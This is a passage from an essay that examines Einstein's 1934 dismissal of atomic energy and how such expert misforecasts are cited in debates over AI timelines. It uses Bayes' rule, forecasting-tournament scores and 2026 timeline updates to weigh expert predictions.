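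The forecast also had no time limit. Physicists had identified the neutron less than three years earlier and had discovered artificial radioactivity in 1934. To be nearly sure that atomic energy would never be practical, Einstein had to assume that physicists would never find a suitable reaction, even though the field was moving quickly. He could reasonably have said that he saw no prospect of it in the next few years, but a claim about all future physics needed much stronger support.

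Fermi's ten per cent estimate does little to excuse Einstein's near-certainty in 1934, because Einstein was ruling out every reaction in every element, for good. Fermi was a leading expert on neutrons and gave those low odds after fission had been discovered, but he was judging only one reaction in one element, on a few weeks' evidence.

It is debatable how much weight Einstein's opinion deserved. He was the leading authority on the equivalence of mass and energy, but the disagreement in 1934 was about how often particles hit nuclei and what happened when they did. According to AIP's *The Nuclear Age*, the study of nuclei had "scant effect" on Einstein in the 1930s, and the physicists who visited him in 1939 wanted political help, not scientific advice. In Pittsburgh he was repeating the experimenters' own accounting, as any well-read physicist might have done. That makes his mistake easier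 to understand, but it also gave him reason to be less confident than Rutherford, who, in the New York Times version of his moonshine remark, limited his claim to the means and knowledge then available.

It was therefore hard for Einstein to predict the outcome correctly, but he could have been less confident. From what he knew in December 1934, he could have told the reporters that bombardment would always use more energy than it released unless someone found a self-spreading reaction. He could have added that nobody had found one and that he didn't know whether anybody would. He had already said most of this in a newspaper statement in 1920.

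## How the quotation is used in arguments about AI

Freethink's *We are spectacularly bad at predicting the future*, an article about AI from around 2023, opens with Einstein's remark without his reasons. It uses the popular "slightest indication" wording, whose source is doubtful, and drops the square brackets. It then cites the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who in 1957 ruled out a manned voyage to the Moon, twelve years before the landing. The article also describes forecasts that were too hopeful and concludes that nobody knows whether AI will transform society or stall.

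Other writers tell similar stories about other scientists. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, cites Rutherford's "moonshine" and says we face similar uncertainty about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all intellectual work. He says Rutherford rejected the idea that anyone could ever harness nuclear power, but leaves out Rutherford's qualification about present means and knowledge. Einstein appears in the same passage as someone who got it right, because Korinek compares the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings to Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. The philosopher Toby Ord uses Rutherford and Fermi as examples in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival.

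The most developed version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that no event will make everyone agree that AGI is close. He cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and helped achieve it two years later. He also cites Fermi, who gave a chain reaction in uranium a ten per cent chance less than four years before he ran one. Yudkowsky reasons that if the people closest to the work couldn't foresee it, others had even less chance. He also describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from "atomic fission" in 1933, although fission was not discovered until 1938.

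### What a dismissal is worth

People draw three conclusions from these stories: that experts can be wrong, that their dismissals carry little weight, and that AI will probably arrive sooner than they say. These claims need very different amounts of evidence, which Bayes' rule makes clear:

odds after a dismissal = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio here is the chance that experts dismiss a technology that is about to arrive, divided by the chance that they dismiss one that isn't.

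In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 proposed technologies will arrive within ten years. Experts dismiss 40 per cent of those that will arrive and 80 per cent of those that won't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5. A dismissal therefore halves a technology's odds of arriving from 1:9 to 1:18, which lowers its chance from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, because experts dismiss 760 technologies and 40 of those arrive.

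A single genuine case, such as Einstein's remark, is enough to show that experts can be wrong.

Dismissals are weak evidence only if the ratio is close to 1, meaning that experts dismiss technologies about equally often whether or not they are about to arrive. The claim that AI will probably arrive sooner than experts say requires a much higher ratio. The ratio would have to be more than 9 to raise a 10 per cent chance above 50 per cent. If experts dismiss 80 per cent of the technologies that don't arrive, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if they dismiss every one that does. A dismissal would then raise the chance from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent at most.

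A list of famous errors can't supply the ratio because of a selection effect. In the invented example, a collector could find 40 genuine failed dismissals, even though a dismissal still halves the odds of success. If experts had instead dismissed 80 of the 100 successful technologies, their dismissals would be worthless as evidence, and the collector could find 80. Someone with 40 stories can't tell which case they came from, because people rarely write articles about the 720 dismissals that were correct.

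Yudkowsky offers a reason to think the ratio is close to 1. He says that experts who confidently talk of "fifty years" usually don't see how to do the thing, and that this feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. Einstein's answer in Pittsburgh fits this description well, since he could have given much the same answer ten years earlier.

A dismissal deserves more weight when its reasoning covers more of the possible methods. Einstein's argument ruled out only bombardment, whereas a physicist who rejects a perpetual-motion machine relies on the conservation of energy, which rules out every design, including those nobody has thought of. An average over all experts and technologies would hide this difference.

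The ten-year limit could also change how a forecast is judged. If Einstein had said "not within ten years", a strict judge might have marked him correct, because by December 1944 the United States had large reactors making plutonium but no nuclear power station and no finished bomb.

### Forecasts that came too early

Overly optimistic forecasts are just as easy to list. Alex Lewyt, the head of a vacuum-cleaner company, said in 1955 that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would probably exist within ten years. Freethink quotes a 1966 report in Time that 82 scientists expected a permanent base on the Moon long before 2000 and a landing on Mars by then.

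AI experts have also made mistaken forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He was right about the outcome, but it took forty years.

Such a list has the same selection effect, so it can't show that AI always arrives late. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered a broader, more useful collection of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported in 2012 that in over a third of them the date was 15 to 25 years away. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like predictions that had already failed. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the early record in 2016 and found the most hype between 1956 and 1973, but he thought that later accounts exaggerated it.

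More recently, Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that this didn't happen and that Musk now expects AI to be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply. But when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", and the prediction came true. Either episode alone would give a misleading idea of how reliable Marcus's dismissals are.

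### A limit on confidence, and Fermi's ten per cent

Yudkowsky could reply that he used his list to argue that nobody should be confident AGI is far away, not to predict when it will arrive. He says that a technology doesn't always arrive two years after somebody says "fifty years".

The examples are better used as a reason to distrust near-certainty about a fast-moving field, since Einstein, Rutherford and Wright were eminent, very sure and wrong. It's much harder to say how far one's confidence should fall. In the invented example above, somebody who says "95 per cent sure it won't arrive" after a dismissal is about right. The same caution applies to hopeful forecasts. Yudkowsky thinks confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, which would count against a confident date five years away as much as one fifty years away.

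Fermi is the hardest case to classify because he gave a probability, and it wasn't tiny. Yudkowsky has argued in an online discussion that Fermi had no good reason to be 90 per cent confident in something false. He says natural materials that could easily sustain a chain reaction would have burned themselves out long ago, but some of those left might be only slightly too stable, and engineers could purify and arrange them until they sustained one. He also warns that inventing excuses for failed forecasts trains people to be confident in false things.

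Some of his critics answered that many nuclei can split but cannot sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 is the only nucleus found in nature in any quantity that can sustain one with slow neutrons. Its half-life is 700 million years, about 4,400 times that of the next longest-lived nucleus of this kind, so its survival on Earth looks like luck. Another critic compared Fermi to someone who says a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on 1 and then rolls a 1.

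The critics are right that one outcome can't settle whether Fermi's estimate was good. A forecaster who says "ten per cent" on ten occasions should see the event happen about once. The success of the Chicago pile favours an estimate of 50 per cent over Fermi's by only five to one, and we would need many more of his estimates to judge his calibration. Yudkowsky's physical argument does more to show why the possibility deserved attention than what the number should have been.

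Another criticism is that Fermi treated a ten per cent chance as if it were zero. His prompt experiments are evidence against this, but his reply of "Nuts!" to the suggestion of secrecy supports it.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

The selection effect largely disappears if people record their forecasts before the answers are known and all the forecasts are then scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts from a tournament held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant subject or "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025.

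Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

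| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' 2.3 per cent expressed about as much doubt as Einstein's remark. These forecasts are much better data than a list of quotations, because the institute chose the questions before it knew the answers. But they amount to fewer than four independent tests, because rapid progress in language models accounts for most of the results.

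The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. So a general rule that experts underestimate technological progress can't explain these forecasters' errors on AI.

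Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship to people's views on long-term risks, so doing well on the MATH question does not give someone much authority on when AI might threaten humanity.

Experts have also underestimated progress in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts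 somewhat slower, and company leaders a little faster.

Todd's most striking example is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. The survey is a better modern counterpart to Einstein's remark than most of the quotations, because it records what a whole field expected. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

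There is decent evidence that forecasters have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve on difficult tests. That doesn't show they expect AGI too late, because AGI involves many abilities that these tests don't measure. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, and Todd says he had corrected his by the end of 2025.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed forecasts of AI, has revised them quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to the best human research team, would exist before 2029.

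In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up from AI had been under 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive model.

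Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are reacting too strongly. He says METR's estimate concerns AI research, which many sceptics already accept AI may automate. They doubt that this would quickly lead to AI that is better than people at everything else, since progress in other fields may require data that is slow to collect.

Tadepalli also doubts how much of the speed-up comes from AI, because Anthropic has probably been running more experiments. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times faster, as he had earlier assumed, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98 per cent of them rather than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40 per cent of headcount, which on his assumptions implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

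Tadepalli's argument is much better than Einstein's because he gives a date, says which step he doubts, and makes clear what evidence would bear on it. A reader who thinks he is wrong can dispute the calculation or the bottleneck, but Einstein's error about atomic energy doesn't help with either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two and puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

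### How AI in 2026 differs from atomic energy in 1934

In 1934 progress towards atomic power depended on a reaction nobody had found. AI in 2026 advances through systems that already work, and forecasters can measure how fast they improve. Forecasts of rapid progress are therefore much easier to justify for AI now than they were for atomic power in 1934. The difference also weakens the analogy, because Einstein overlooked the possibility of a discovery, while the people who were wrong about MATH and the Olympiad mostly underestimated how far existing methods would go.

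After the discovery of fission, physicists could measure how far k, the neutron multiplication factor, fell short of the 1 needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Nobody has an equivalent number for AGI. Test scores could keep rising while some necessary ability is still missing, or existing methods could turn out to be enough, which is reason to doubt both confident dates for AGI and confident dismissals of it.

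Most of the famous physicists who spoke about atomic energy in the mid-1930s doubted it, whereas many AI experts in 2026 expect very rapid progress. Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think it could arrive as soon as 2027. Others disagree, including Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. If Einstein's error is quoted to show that experts can't be trusted, the same argument applies to the experts who expect rapid progress.

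The optimists can make a better argument with Bayes' rule. In the invented example, experts decline to dismiss 60 per cent of the technologies that arrive and only 20 per cent of those that don't. An expert's refusal to dismiss a technology triples the odds that it will arrive, which raises a 10 per cent chance to 25 per cent. If real experts behave at all like this, the number of them who now take rapid progress seriously is evidence for it. But this argument assumes that expert judgement is worth something, so people who have used Einstein to argue that it is worthless can't also use this argument.

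The optimists' forecasts would be weaker evidence if the optimists would make them regardless of the facts. Freethink recommends asking who benefits when a prediction comes true. AI companies need investors to believe in rapid progress, while Einstein had no obvious financial interest in atomic energy's failure. Todd's scores suggest that company leaders have nevertheless been fairly accurate lately, since what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.
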